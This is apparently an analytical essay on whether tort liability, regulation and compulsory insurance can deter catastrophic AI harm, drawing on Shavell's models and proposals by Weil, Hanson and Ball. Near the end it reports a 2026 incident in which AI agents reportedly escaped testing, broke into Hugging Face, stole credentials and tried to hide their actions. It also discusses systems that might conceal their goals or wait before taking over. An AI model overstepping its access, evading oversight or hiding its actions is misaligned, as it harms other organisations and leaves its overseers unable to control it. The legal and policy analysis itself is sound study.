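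In February 2026, Ball again proposed a role for private bodies, but this time they would check whether AI developers followed their own safety policies. California now required large developers to publish these policies, but nobody independent checked compliance. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* compared the companies to a Walmart that published its accounts but had no auditor. Ball wanted private experts to do the audits, perhaps because an insurer required them before covering a developer's legal liability. Tort law would then support the audits, because a company that feared lawsuits would want the insurance. Ball did not offer developers a safe harbor in return for being audited. He disclosed that he advised an AI insurance startup and owned a small stake in it.

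He said the plan could fail if the industry captured the auditors, small companies couldn't afford them, or the audits became a box-checking exercise. *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), a critique in Truth on the Market, discussed such bodies under a heading that included the phrase "illusions of independence." In a mid-2026 discussion on Ball's site, *What if the hardest disagreements around frontier AI are not technical*, readers pointed to another weakness, which they said Ball had acknowledged. If auditors check a company only against its own policy, the company can pass by writing an easy one. One reader suggested that auditors also look for profitable opportunities the company had turned down for safety reasons.

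In June, Ball (2026) announced in *That Untravell'd World* that he was joining OpenAI to lead a new policy team. He had already published his safe harbor proposals and the more court-friendly writing that followed. But OpenAI is one of the companies whose liability he has spent much of his career discussing, so any later proposal from him to limit that liability deserves extra scrutiny.

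## Rules first, with tort law in support

Ball's early proposals would have protected developers from lawsuits if they accepted private rules. Other scholars want the government to set the rules and still allow lawsuits. They think courts can help control AI risk but can't be the main way to control it.

### Shavell's four tests

The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, offered a general way to choose between lawsuits and safety rules. His article, which a law journal published in 1984, compares them on four points:

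- whether private parties or the government know more about the risk
- whether the people who cause harm could pay for all of it
- whether their victims would sue
- how much each system costs to run

A homeowner who cuts down a tree knows far more than any agency about whether it will hit his neighbor's garage, so liability suits that kind of accident. Rules make more sense when everyone knows the danger, as with speeding past a school, or when judging it takes expertise that private parties lack. AI companies have most of the expertise about their own models, which favors liability, as Weil argues. But *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) points out that a court applying negligence needs much the same information as a regulator, because it also has to decide which precautions were worth taking. Under strict liability, it only has to measure the harm. The companies' expertise is therefore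 a better argument for Weil's strict liability proposal than for the ordinary negligence law that Thierer and Glock would rely on. The government may also know more than the companies about some dangers, such as how close a terrorist group is to making a biological weapon.

For the largest harms, companies' limited ability to pay favors regulation over liability. Shavell's examples are hotel fires, dam collapses and nuclear accidents, which can cost more than the responsible company owns. An AI catastrophe clearly belongs on that list, but a large developer could easily compensate the victims of an AI agent that emptied a few bank accounts. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit a company's liability because they consider an enormous award unfair. A developer might then avoid paying part of the damages even if it had the money.

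Whether victims would sue depends on the kind of accident. They may not sue if they can't tell who caused the harm. Shavell's example is lung cancer, which might come from a workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes. The victims of an AI system that hides what it did may not sue either. Even a victim who knows what happened may lose. Iskandar Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes an OpenAI agent that spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without his permission, after he had logged it into his grocery account. If a court found him even 1% at fault for logging it in, he would recover nothing in a negligence case in four states and the District of Columbia. The likelihood of a successful suit therefore favors liability for a crash or an obvious hack, and rules for harm that is hidden or spread thinly over many people.

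Liability seems cheaper to run than regulation, because courts only have to act after an accident, whereas inspectors need salaries whether or not anything goes wrong. The saving is greatest when accidents are rare. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so inspecting them might not cost much, and a trial over the punitive damages Weil proposes could be very expensive. Running costs matter least for catastrophes, because either system would cost very little compared with a trillion-dollar disaster.

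### Why Shavell would usually use both

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell worked out what to do when these considerations conflict. In his model, a firm spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best choice for society is the x that minimizes

x + p(x) × h

Each firm knows its own h. The regulator knows only how h varies across firms, so it has to set one standard for all of them. The safest firms then spend too much on care and the most dangerous spend too little. Liability lets each firm adjust to its own risk, but the firm spends too little if it might escape a suit or be unable to pay. If q is the chance of a suit and y is the firm's assets, the firm minimizes

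x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller)

Shavell gives an example in which an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the firm. Without liability, the best standard would require every firm to spend $86.12 on care. The table shows how that standard changes when firms can also be sued.

| Firm's assets | Chance of a suit | Better method if used alone | Best standard if used with liability | Firms that the standard affects |
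|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those that could do less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those that could do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All |

In the top row, the regulator can set a low standard because the fear of lawsuits already makes most firms spend more than $70. Free-market readers might like this result, since keeping lawsuits allows lighter rules. In the bottom row, lawsuits add nothing because the standard requires more care than any firm would take to avoid damages.

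The most dangerous firms in the bottom row expect to pay 30% of the harm from an accident. A developer with $20 billion that risks a $1 trillion catastrophe would expect to pay at most 2%. Exactly where lawsuits stop helping depends on Shavell's invented numbers, but 2% is so low that preventing that catastrophe would probably require relying almost entirely on rules. Liability could still make the developer careful about smaller accidents.

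However, the model assumes that the regulator knows p(x), meaning how much safety a given amount of care provides. Weil denies that anyone knows this for advanced AI. If he is right, the regulator can't calculate a sensible standard, and this part of the case for rules is weaker. The company doesn't know p(x) either, though liability gives it a reason to find out. Shavell also considers a version in which the regulator knows something about the danger that firms don't. In that version, liability works worst when firms underestimate the risk.

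### Tort law as a stopgap

Van der Merwe and colleagues would use tort law mainly to fill the gap until the United States properly regulates advanced AI, and to support that regulation afterward. They stress that developers can already be liable under existing law. Besides the escaped computer worm, they imagine a model that hacks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money, and a criminal who uses a model its developer never checked for misuse to write a worm. They think a developer that failed to take reasonable care could plausibly be liable in all three cases.

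The criminal's worm is the hardest case to predict. Courts tend not to hold a company liable for a crime someone else commits with its product if the company could not have foreseen the crime. AI companies have acknowledged that people may misuse their models, which makes this defense harder to use. But some courts have protected gun makers from suits over foreseeable crimes, partly because they thought such suits would be bad for society.

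Van der Merwe and colleagues also warn of something like the winner's curse, the tendency for an auction to go to the bidder who most overestimates what the item is worth. Suppose five companies build equally dangerous models, each with a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion accident. Releasing a model would earn a company $6 million, which is less than the $10 million of expected harm. The companies estimate the chance of an accident at 0.3%, 0.7%, 1%, 1.3% and 1.7%. These estimates are right on average, but the most optimistic company expects to pay only $3 million in damages, so it releases its model while the other four do not. Under liability alone, the company that most underestimates the risk can go ahead, whereas a rule can require all five to take precautions.

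A trial might not correct the mistake well, because judges and juries would need expert witnesses, and many leading researchers have close professional and social ties to AI companies. A regulator would have to hire from the same small field, so this seems as much a problem for rules as for lawsuits.

### Weil's reply

Weil answered three months later that liability should be "the ideal centerpiece of AI regulation," with other policies to fill its gaps. He thinks companies that expect to pay for harm will probably take any precaution that is clearly worth its cost, even if no rule requires it. For less obvious precautions, he expects regulators to make some rules too strict and others too lax, which would hold back more innovation than liability would for the same amount of safety. He also repeats that rules give companies little reason to invent new precautions.

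Weil's strongest point is about inventing new practices. His claim that companies would adopt the obvious ones anyway assumes that they expect to pay damages, which his opponents doubt for the largest harms. A company that considers its model harmless might skip even a cheap, well-known precaution. Weil's insurance requirement should help with such overconfidence, but if insurers disagreed about the risk, the developer could look for the most optimistic one.

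They also differ over the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what nuclear power companies owe after an accident and requires them to insure up to that limit. Weil objects to it as a model for AI because the public bears the risk of any harm above the limit. He thinks this arrangement makes sense if liability is meant to compensate victims, but not if it is meant to prevent catastrophes. He somewhat overstates the disagreement, since van der Merwe and colleagues mention the act only as an example of a statute that changed liability law.

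Weil also accepts that liability can't solve every problem. A developer may be unable to stop a foreign government's hackers from stealing its model, however much it would owe for the consequences. For the most advanced models, he would therefore consider combining security rules with direct help from the government.

### How rules and lawsuits can work together

The loosest way to combine rules with tort law is to use safety standards as evidence. Haykel says courts have difficulty deciding what reasonable care requires because AI lacks clear standards. If companies had to publish their safety methods, courts could compare a defendant's methods with those of the rest of the industry. He suggests that legislatures go further and presume a developer liable when a plaintiff shows that an AI agent caused an injury by departing from published reliability methods or industry best practices. The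 developer could then defend itself by proving that it had followed the applicable standards. Haykel leaves catastrophes out of his analysis, but the same presumption could help someone injured in a near miss.

A binding rule has a stronger effect. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, a company that breaks a safety rule is automatically negligent if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm that followed. Suppose a statute requires developers to test whether their models can carry out cyberattacks. One developer skips the test, and its model shuts down a hospital's computers. The hospital does not have to persuade a jury that a careful company would have run the test, though it still has to show that skipping the test led to the damage. If the model had recommended the wrong dose of a drug, skipping the test would not automatically make the developer negligent.

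Courts treat compliance with regulations as evidence of care, but not normally as a complete defense. A developer that followed every regulation could still lose in court if it ignored a precaution that most of its competitors took, so companies have a reason to do more than the regulations require. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that making compliance a complete defense would give companies less reason to improve on rules written while AI safety was still poorly understood.

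*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) argues that compliance with safety standards should sometimes block tort suits entirely and sometimes only reduce the penalty. Its reasoning is that courts make mistakes, and unpredictable lawsuits discourage companies from entering a market or developing products that would benefit other people. For AI catastrophes, a reduced penalty seems safer than complete protection, because nobody can yet be confident that the standards are good enough.

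A federal AI law could also block tort suits by accident. Judges sometimes decide that a federal safety law displaces state tort law, either because the two conflict or because Congress meant to regulate the whole subject itself. Weil told Filan in an interview that this would be a really bad outcome for AI. He thinks Congress could avoid it fairly easily with a savings clause, a sentence stating that the new law does not displace tort suits. But in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a suit over a car without a driver's airbag, even though the federal safety statute had a savings clause. The suit conflicted with a regulation that deliberately gave carmakers a choice of safety devices. An AI law that offered developers similar choices could produce the same result.

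Weil's preferred way to combine regulation and liability is a license that depends on insurance. The regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do and require the developer to carry enough coverage, rather than approve or reject the model itself. The developer could release the model if it found an insurer at a price it could afford, or if its investors put up enough money to cover the risk. The regulator would not need to know how to make the model safe.

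The regulator would still need to estimate the worst case, and its estimate could determine which developers get a license. If insurers offered at most $10 billion of coverage, a regulator that demanded $100 billion would in practice deny a license to any developer that couldn't raise the rest.

### Whether liability is still an alternative to regulation

Weil calls compulsory insurance "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation. For a developer, it would work much like an approval system, since an official would set a condition that the developer had to meet before release. If liability is combined with regulation in the ways Weil accepts, it is therefore not the complete alternative to regulation that its free-market case promises.

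A narrower version of the free-market case still holds. Under Weil's plan, officials would mostly decide how much money must be available to pay for harm a model causes, and would leave most decisions about how to build it to the developer. That should appeal to readers who share Hayek's doubt that officials know enough to design an industry, but it will disappoint those who want Thierer's permissionless innovation, because the developer would need permission. For harms that developers can easily pay for, a legislature could adopt strict liability without an insurance requirement or a new agency, and in those cases liability would be an alternative to regulation.

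## Whether liability deters harms too large for anyone to pay

Liability can replace a regulator only if the prospect of paying makes a developer careful. That prospect deters less once the possible harm exceeds what the developer owns. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay a court award in full, and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how much care such a company would take.

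### How limited assets weaken the incentive

As in Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation, x is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of an accident, h is the harm and y is the company's assets. If victims are certain to sue, a strictly liable company minimizes

x + p(x) × (h or y, whichever is smaller)

Someone who owns $30,000, for example, treats an accident that does $100,000 of harm exactly like one that does $30,000.

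Suppose an AI developer has $10 billion in assets and no insurance. Its system might do $100 billion of harm, and a $50 million precaution would cut the chance of that by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution saves society $100 million in expected harm, so it is worth buying. But the developer can lose no more than its $10 billion in assets, so the precaution saves it only $10 million, and it declines to buy it.

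| Possible harm | Expected harm prevented | Saving to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 million | $1 million |
| $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $10 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $10 million |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $10 million |

A developer with more than $50 billion would buy the precaution, and investors value some AI companies well above that. But a court can collect only what a company owns, and much of an AI company's valuation reflects expected future profits. Those expectations might disappear after a disaster.

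Limited assets also affect whether a company takes on a dangerous project. Shavell's example is an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses because the utility has only $100 million to lose. Weil gave Filan a more extreme example, a developer with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one in a million chance of destroying the world. If human extinction is an $80 quadrillion loss, as in Weil's $81 billion example, the expected harm is $80 billion and the expected profit is $50 billion. The project is very attractive to the developer, even though its expected harm to the world outweighs its expected benefits unless other people gain a lot from it.

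### Why negligence may work better here

Shavell also found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability, which is a difficulty for Weil's proposal. Suppose the $50 million precaution lowers the chance of the accident from 0.6% to 0.5%. A strictly liable developer still reduces its expected liability by only $10 million by buying it. Under negligence, a developer that buys the precaution owes nothing even if the accident happens. One that skips it expects to pay 0.6% of $10 billion, or $60 million, so the developer does better to buy it for $50 million.

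This advantage has limits. If the precaution lowered the chance from 0.2% to 0.1%, skipping it would cost the developer only $20 million in expected damages, so the developer would skip it under either rule. The court also has to know which precaution to demand, and Weil doubts that anyone knows this for advanced AI. And negligence does little to discourage a careful company from a project that is too dangerous even with care.

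A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, qualifies Shavell's result, which assumed that care takes effort rather than money. The paper finds that if care costs money, companies take more care under strict liability than under negligence. Money spent on safety is no longer there for a court to collect, so a company that might go bankrupt is partly spending money that would otherwise go to its victims. But this makes little difference for rare disasters. With a 0.6% chance of an accident, it effectively takes about half a cent off each dollar the company spends on safety.

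Besides insurance and safety rules, Shavell considers three other remedies. A government could require companies to hold a minimum level of assets, but this would keep out companies that could afford the expected harm but not the worst case. It could also make a parent company or another business partner liable, which helps if the partner has money and some control over the risk. However, ten defendants with $10 billion each, the assets of the developer in the table, could pay for only 1% of a $10 trillion disaster. Finally, the government could threaten managers with prison, which they would fear even if their company had run out of money.

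### Bankruptcy, collapse and extinction

Weil counts three situations as harms that nobody could compensate. In the first, the harm bankrupts the developer but the courts still work. At $10 million per life, a $10 billion insurance policy would cover about 1,000 deaths. If the developer's AI system killed 10,000 people, their families could still divide whatever the developer and its insurer had, so the developer would have some reason to avoid the accident.

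Liability may fail to deter a catastrophe because the developer couldn't pay for the harm, or because the disaster would be so disruptive that the courts would stop working. A trillion-dollar insurance policy would solve a large part of the first problem. It would not help with the second, because nobody could order the developer to pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate the two problems in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. Earlier economists had used the same terms for injurers who can't pay and for injurers whom the law never reaches.

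The third situation is extinction, which would leave no victims to sue. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, notes that even governments could not pay for it. For lesser catastrophes, a government could act as the insurer of last resort, as it does for some terrorism losses.

Developers have private reasons to avoid harms too large for anyone to pay for. A collapse of society would probably ruin a developer as thoroughly as a lawsuit would, and extinction would kill its managers and their families. But these losses are tiny compared with everyone else's. Weil wants the law to make developers take the deaths of the other eight billion people into account.

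### What the near-miss remedy requires

Since nobody can collect damages after a disaster too large for anyone to pay for, Weil would charge developers beforehand, through punitive damages for near misses. This works only if a smaller accident with the same underlying cause usually comes before the catastrophe, and if the victims of that accident find out who was responsible and sue.

Weil told Filan that the remedy works as long as a developer expects that its system will probably cause at least one small accident before it causes a catastrophe. If a statute announced the punitive damages in advance, developers might take enough care that none of them ever had to pay. Filan would rather have ten cases than one, because some victims never sue and several verdicts would average out the errors of individual juries. Weil agreed but acknowledged that this might seem callous.

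A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, questioned whether the small accidents would come first. If AI systems improve as suddenly as some people fear, a system with a 50% chance of taking over could become almost certain of success by waiting a short time. The commenter still thought near misses were likely, but said that people who believe in a sudden runaway should not count on them.

Weil answers that waiting is also risky for the system, because its developers might retrain it and change its goals. So it might act early, despite poor odds, and fail. Other systems might be shortsighted. The system in his clinical trial example may have no reason to avoid getting caught, because by then it has its results. Weil adds that even if one system gives no warning, a slightly different version might.

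The shortsighted system is a weaker example than it looks. Weil accepts that punitive damages should be lower if the developer could show it was confident that the system had only narrow goals, because it may then not have risked anything very bad. But a system with narrow goals is also the kind most likely to get caught in a small accident, since a system with more ambitious goals has more reason to hide them. The systems that produce the most near misses may therefore not be the most dangerous.

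Weil says he does not know how common near misses will be. He writes that it may be rational for developers and their insurers to run too large a risk of catastrophe if they can be confident that near misses won't happen.

### Hiding the warning signs

A developer could also prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. The elasticities in Weil's formula do little to discourage this. His better reply is that punitive damages should not fall just because small accidents become rarer. If the court bases the award on how likely an accident was before the system's release, a less likely accident leads to a larger award.

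Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets releases a system that has a 0.05% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $500 million. The system also has a 50% chance of causing a small accident first, so the court must award $1 billion after that accident for the developer's expected payment to equal the expected harm. The developer could add a filter that blocks small accidents but has no effect on the catastrophe, or pay for research that cuts both risks by 90%. The table leaves out compensation for the small accident.

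| Developer's choice | Chance of a small accident | Award needed | What the developer expects to pay | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | $1 billion | $500 million | 0.05% |
| Filter that blocks 90% | 5% | $10 billion | $500 million | 0.05% |
| Filter that blocks 99% | 0.5% | $100 billion | $50 million | 0.05% |
| Research | 5% | $1 billion | $50 million | 0.005% |

Weil's reply works for the weaker filter, which saves the developer nothing because the award becomes ten times as large when accidents become a tenth as common. With the stronger filter, the award would have to be $100 billion, but the developer can pay only $10 billion, so its expected payment falls as much as it would with the research. If the filter costs $40 million and the research costs $200 million, the developer will buy the filter. The catastrophe will be as likely as before, and nobody will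 get a warning.

It would be hard to block 99% of small accidents without addressing their cause, and Weil sees no strong reason to expect this kind of failure. But even an honest company would fail this way if it fixed every visible problem cheaply and moved on.

Trout doubts the remedy for related reasons. Accidents that share a cause with extinction might be hard to identify, and he expects courts' estimates of the connection to vary widely and to miss much of the available information. A developer would learn very little about what to fix from an award based on such an uncertain estimate. Trout suggests that companies might consider it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety. Any large lawsuit carries that risk, but it is greater here because so much of the award would depend on which expert the jury believed.

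### The ceiling on punitive damages

Developers can be judgment-proof under the near-miss remedy too. In Weil's $81 billion example, the chance of extinction was one in a million. If it were one in 10,000, the expected harm would be $8 trillion, which no developer could pay. A court could spread the $8 trillion over 800 lawsuits, at $10 billion each, but the same developer would owe all of it. Spreading the award helps only if the developer can earn enough between lawsuits to keep paying, or if other companies share the cost.

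Under the remedy, a developer's expected payment cannot exceed its assets multiplied by the chance of a near miss. If a near miss is certain, a developer with $10 billion can cover an expected harm of up to $10 billion, which corresponds to a one in 8 million chance of extinction. If the chance of a near miss is 10%, the limit falls to one in 80 million. Even if a near miss is certain, a company with $1 trillion could cover only a one in 80,000 chance of extinction.

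Weil told Filan that if a system had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the award itself would be too big. But he seemed to think the remedy could handle chances of one in 100 or one in 1,000. At $10 million per life, those awards would be $800 trillion and $80 trillion, respectively.

An award too large to pay can still deter a developer, because a single near miss would cost it everything it owned. If near misses were likely, that might be enough to stop a release. But the developer would lose the same amount whether the chance of extinction was one in 10,000 or one in 100. Reducing that chance 100-fold would not lower the damages it expected to pay unless it also made near misses less likely.

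Filan pointed out that many people put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%, though not from any one system. If 100 systems shared a 10% risk equally, each would have a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, far above the ceiling. The remedy is therefore least useful to the people most worried about catastrophe. It suits disasters that are too large to compensate but far short of extinction. A large developer could pay the $2 billion award in the clinical trial example.

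### Whether managers ignore remote disasters

Ball objects more generally that managers avoid thinking about the worst disasters. In Hyperdimensional, he mentions empirical evidence that liability does little to prevent such disasters, but he does not describe it.

Shavell's model predicts similar behavior without assuming that managers avoid thinking about disasters. The developer in the first table has a good reason to ignore harm above $10 billion, but it would still pay $5 million for a precaution that saved it $10 million. If Ball is right, its managers would refuse even that. Evidence for his claim would therefore have to show companies turning down precautions that cost less than they would save the companies themselves. Showing that companies spend too little on preventing disasters would not be enough, since Shavell's model predicts that too.

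Ball's claim is plausible, but the argument for it is thin. If true, it counts more against ordinary liability than against Weil's plan, because managers who ignore a 0.05% chance of catastrophe might still take seriously a 50% chance of a billion-dollar verdict. It would also strengthen the case for safety rules, which apply whether or not managers think about catastrophe.

### Developers who see no danger

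Some developers may have thought about extinction and sincerely concluded that the chance is zero. Their expected damages for extinction would then be zero too, so the threat of liability for it would not affect them. Punitive damages for near misses might, because a developer would only have to believe that juries are worried about extinction. For example, a developer could consider extinction impossible but accept that its AI agents have a 5% chance of hacking into another company's computers. If it also sees a 50% chance that a jury would respond with a $2 billion award, its expected liability is $50 million.

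This makes Weil's plan more effective against skeptics than it first appears, but not fully effective. A developer that is sure its system is harmless may also be sure that its experts can convince a jury, and would then spend the money on the trial. A developer that expects no accidents of any kind would have no reason to respond. Weil relies on compulsory insurance for these companies.

Weil told Filan that a developer might release a system that looked safe "based on everything anyone could know", and that the system might still kill everybody. He thinks no policy short of a ban on systems above some level could prevent this, because part of the problem is technical.

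### The 2026 break-ins as a test

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how a court might treat a near miss. OpenAI called it a "warning shot," according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. California later alleged that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, in incidents that also involved the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. Those allegations are unproven, and the figure counts alleged losses of control, not successful attacks.

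If the incidents count as near misses, they support Hanson's view that small failures will be common. They don't resolve the concern about a system that waits, because a system that can hide its intentions would not appear in a list of failed or detected escapes.

The harm a court could compensate seems small. Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and that its other customer-facing products were unaffected. Its losses were probably mostly the cost of investigating and repairing its systems. Judge Glock said that the break-in caused no actual damages. That seems too strong, because the investigators had to reconstruct about 17,600 of the agents' actions, which cost money.

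At least two lawsuits followed, neither from Hugging Face. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued in September. It claims it was injured because it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the incident, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. It wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers and to change how the company develops AI. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

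The nonprofit relies on California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the nonprofit also cites a new state law that bars defendants from using their AI's autonomy as a defense. But the nonprofit alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly," and a company that did not expect its agents to escape will surely dispute that. The nonprofit's injury is another weak point, because many organizations spent time on the incident, and a judge may not want to let all of them sue.

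California's attorney general sued in November for public nuisance and unfair competition. He asked for an injunction and for civil penalties of $2,500 against each of two defendants for every violation. The penalties would total $400,000 if the court counted 80 violations, and $88 million if it counted each of the 17,600 actions at Hugging Face. Their size would depend mostly on how the court counted violations, and very little on how close the agents came to causing a disaster.

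Both lawsuits ask a judge to change OpenAI's behavior. An order about how a company must test its models works much like a regulation, except that it comes after an accident and binds only one company. Such an order might reduce the danger, but it would not do what Weil and Hanson want, which is to put a price on that danger.

Weil's formula requires a plaintiff with an injury that the defendant can afford to compensate. Suppose Hugging Face sued and proved $5 million in costs, and a jury found that releasing the agents into that test had carried a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm would be $1 billion, and Hugging Face, as the only plaintiff, would receive all of it. That is 200 times its compensation, the same ratio as in the clinical trial example, so it would raise the same constitutional problem.

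Hanson's formula doesn't depend on an injury, but someone would still have to bring the case. The system acted as an agent and could do a wide range of tasks, so it meets at least two of his eight conditions. A jury might find that it meets three more, because the agents reportedly stole credentials and tried to hide what they had done, and because California says OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate. With M at $10 million, F at 3 and $5 million of harm, OpenAI would owe $135 million if two conditions were met and about $3.6 billion if five were.

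A jury using Weil's formula would also have to decide whether the break-in had the same cause that a catastrophe would have. OpenAI responded with more isolated test environments, less internet access, tighter control over its models and more monitoring. These measures make it harder for an agent to escape a test. They do less to address whatever led the agents to break into another company's computers, and that cause matters more once a customer gives an agent internet access. California also alleges that another agent escaped on September 20, after the first improvements, and that its training run continued for two hours before human reviewers intervened.

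The Pulse of NH reports that OpenAI also slowed its development and held back its latest model that month, before any court had ruled. Fear of damages may have contributed, but so may fear of regulators or of another break-in, and outsiders have no good way to tell which motives mattered.

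## Whether insurers could cover and police AI risk

Hanson and Weil would both make AI developers carry liability insurance. If a developer couldn't pay for a disaster, victims could also collect from the insurer. If a developer saw no danger, insurance could still help by involving a company that loses money if it underestimates the risk. In *Foom Liability*, Hanson says people at substantial risk of liability should have to prove they could pay. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) also recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI. Three of its seven authors work for a Japanese insurer or a research lab that shares the insurer's name, and the paper describes AI agents as a major growth market for insurers.

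### How insurance would make a developer careful

After an official decided how much cover a model needed, insurers would examine the model before quoting a price. Weil and his coauthors expect insurers to need evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, to estimate the risk of catastrophe. A safer model would get a lower premium. If every insurer refused, the developer would have to find another way to prove that it could pay.

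In the last section, a developer with $10 billion in assets declined a $50 million precaution against $100 billion of harm because the precaution would save the developer only $10 million in expected damages. The table shows how insurance changes this, assuming that victims can collect both the developer's assets and the insurance, and that the insurer lowers the premium to reflect the precaution.

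| Insurance cover | Most that victims could collect | What the precaution saves the developer |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | $10 million |
| $10 billion | $20 billion | $20 million |
| $40 billion | $50 billion | $50 million |
| $90 billion | $100 billion | $100 million |

The developer needs more than $40 billion of cover before the precaution is worth buying.

Insurers already do some of this checking. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) reports that underwriters, who decide whether to offer a policy and at what price, now ask AI companies for test results and human oversight procedures. But IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* describes only initial signs that insurers weigh a company's AI practices, and people in the industry expect standard methods to take time. Weil and colleagues cite a cybersecurity study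 in which healthcare companies that had adopted a federal security framework saw smaller premium increases. That suggests insurers can reward a safety practice, but not that the reward persuaded any company to adopt it.

As Help Net Security explains, an insurer may also refuse a claim if the company described its practices inaccurately on its application, because those answers can become warranties. This encourages honesty, but the victims of a dishonest developer might get nothing from its insurer. A compulsory scheme would need to make the insurer pay them anyway and then let it recover the money from the developer.

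David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested using insurance to enforce a voluntary industry agreement on safety controls. If staff reported a safety problem internally, an insurer could in some circumstances deny the coverage that protects executives from personal liability. Executives would take such reports seriously, but they might also discourage employees from writing them. Ramakrishnan sees the same danger in lawsuits.

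### When insurance makes a company less careful

Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of harm, which the developer could just afford to pay. A $5 million precaution would cut the chance of the accident by 0.1 percentage points and reduce the developer's expected liability by $10 million, so an uninsured developer buys it. If the developer has full insurance and the insurer can't see whether it took the precaution, the premium stays the same and the developer saves nothing. Economists call this moral hazard. Making the developer pay the first $1 billion would restore only $1 million of the incentive. The developer would buy the precaution only if it had to pay for more than $5 billion of the harm.

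Compulsory insurance therefore depends on how well insurers can observe the care developers take. They can easily check whether a developer ran a test. It is much harder to tell whether the developer fixed the underlying problem or just trained the model to pass, which is also Weil's complaint about regulators. An insurer at least has its own money at stake if it relies on a misleading test. But if its policy pays at most $10 billion, it has no more reason than the developer to care whether a disaster does $10 billion of harm or $10 trillion. Weil's punitive damages for near misses would reduce this problem if the policy covered them.

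A developer's coverage may also end before victims sue. Policies for professional mistakes usually cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If a developer releases a model in 2027 and its victims sue in 2030, the insurer that examined the model may no longer be responsible. By 2030, insurers would know more about the danger and might have refused to renew the developer's coverage. Lawmakers could require the original insurer to cover a model for years after its release. This would matter most for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw them.

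### What insurers sell now

Weil estimates that insurance tends to stop at $10 billion. Policies written specifically for AI are far smaller, with limits of $2 million to $50 million according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. For the developer in the table, a $50 million policy would raise the saving from $10 million to $10.05 million.

In a Wall Street Journal story republished as Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth." The head of the insurance broker Marsh Risk also saw too little capacity, though he said this was changing. Both men work in a business that would gain from more AI insurance, but a buyer has described the same shortage. Anthropic warned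 in its IPO filing that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies commonly list many risks in these filings, so this is a warning rather than an estimate.

The cost of an ordinary lawsuit can already exceed the limits of AI insurance policies. According to S&P Global, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had accused it of pirating their books, which is 30 times the largest policy limit PYMNTS reported.

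Insurers are starting to exclude AI from their other policies. In late 2024, Weil and colleagues cited a law firm that had not yet seen any AI exclusions in traditional insurance. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes the standard forms that most American commercial insurers use, published optional wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. By July, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, according to LaPorte's *Who’s left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (2026). CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* expects insurers to exclude some or all uses of AI when policies are next renewed.

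*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found that insurers explicitly cover some losses and exclude others, while older policies not written for AI may cover the rest by default, which the industry calls "silent" coverage. The broker Aon says silent coverage accounts for more than 90% of the AI risk that insurance covers, so the new exclusions could eliminate most existing protection. The exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but they would also affect developers if uninsured customers demanded that developers bear the losses.

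The market may recover. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares AI with cyberattacks, which older policies also covered without naming them until insurers excluded them and began to sell separate cyber insurance. But the cyber insurance market is still small. Munich Re put it at $14 billion worldwide in 2023, about one-seventh of a single $100 billion claim from a catastrophe.

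### Why these losses are hard to price

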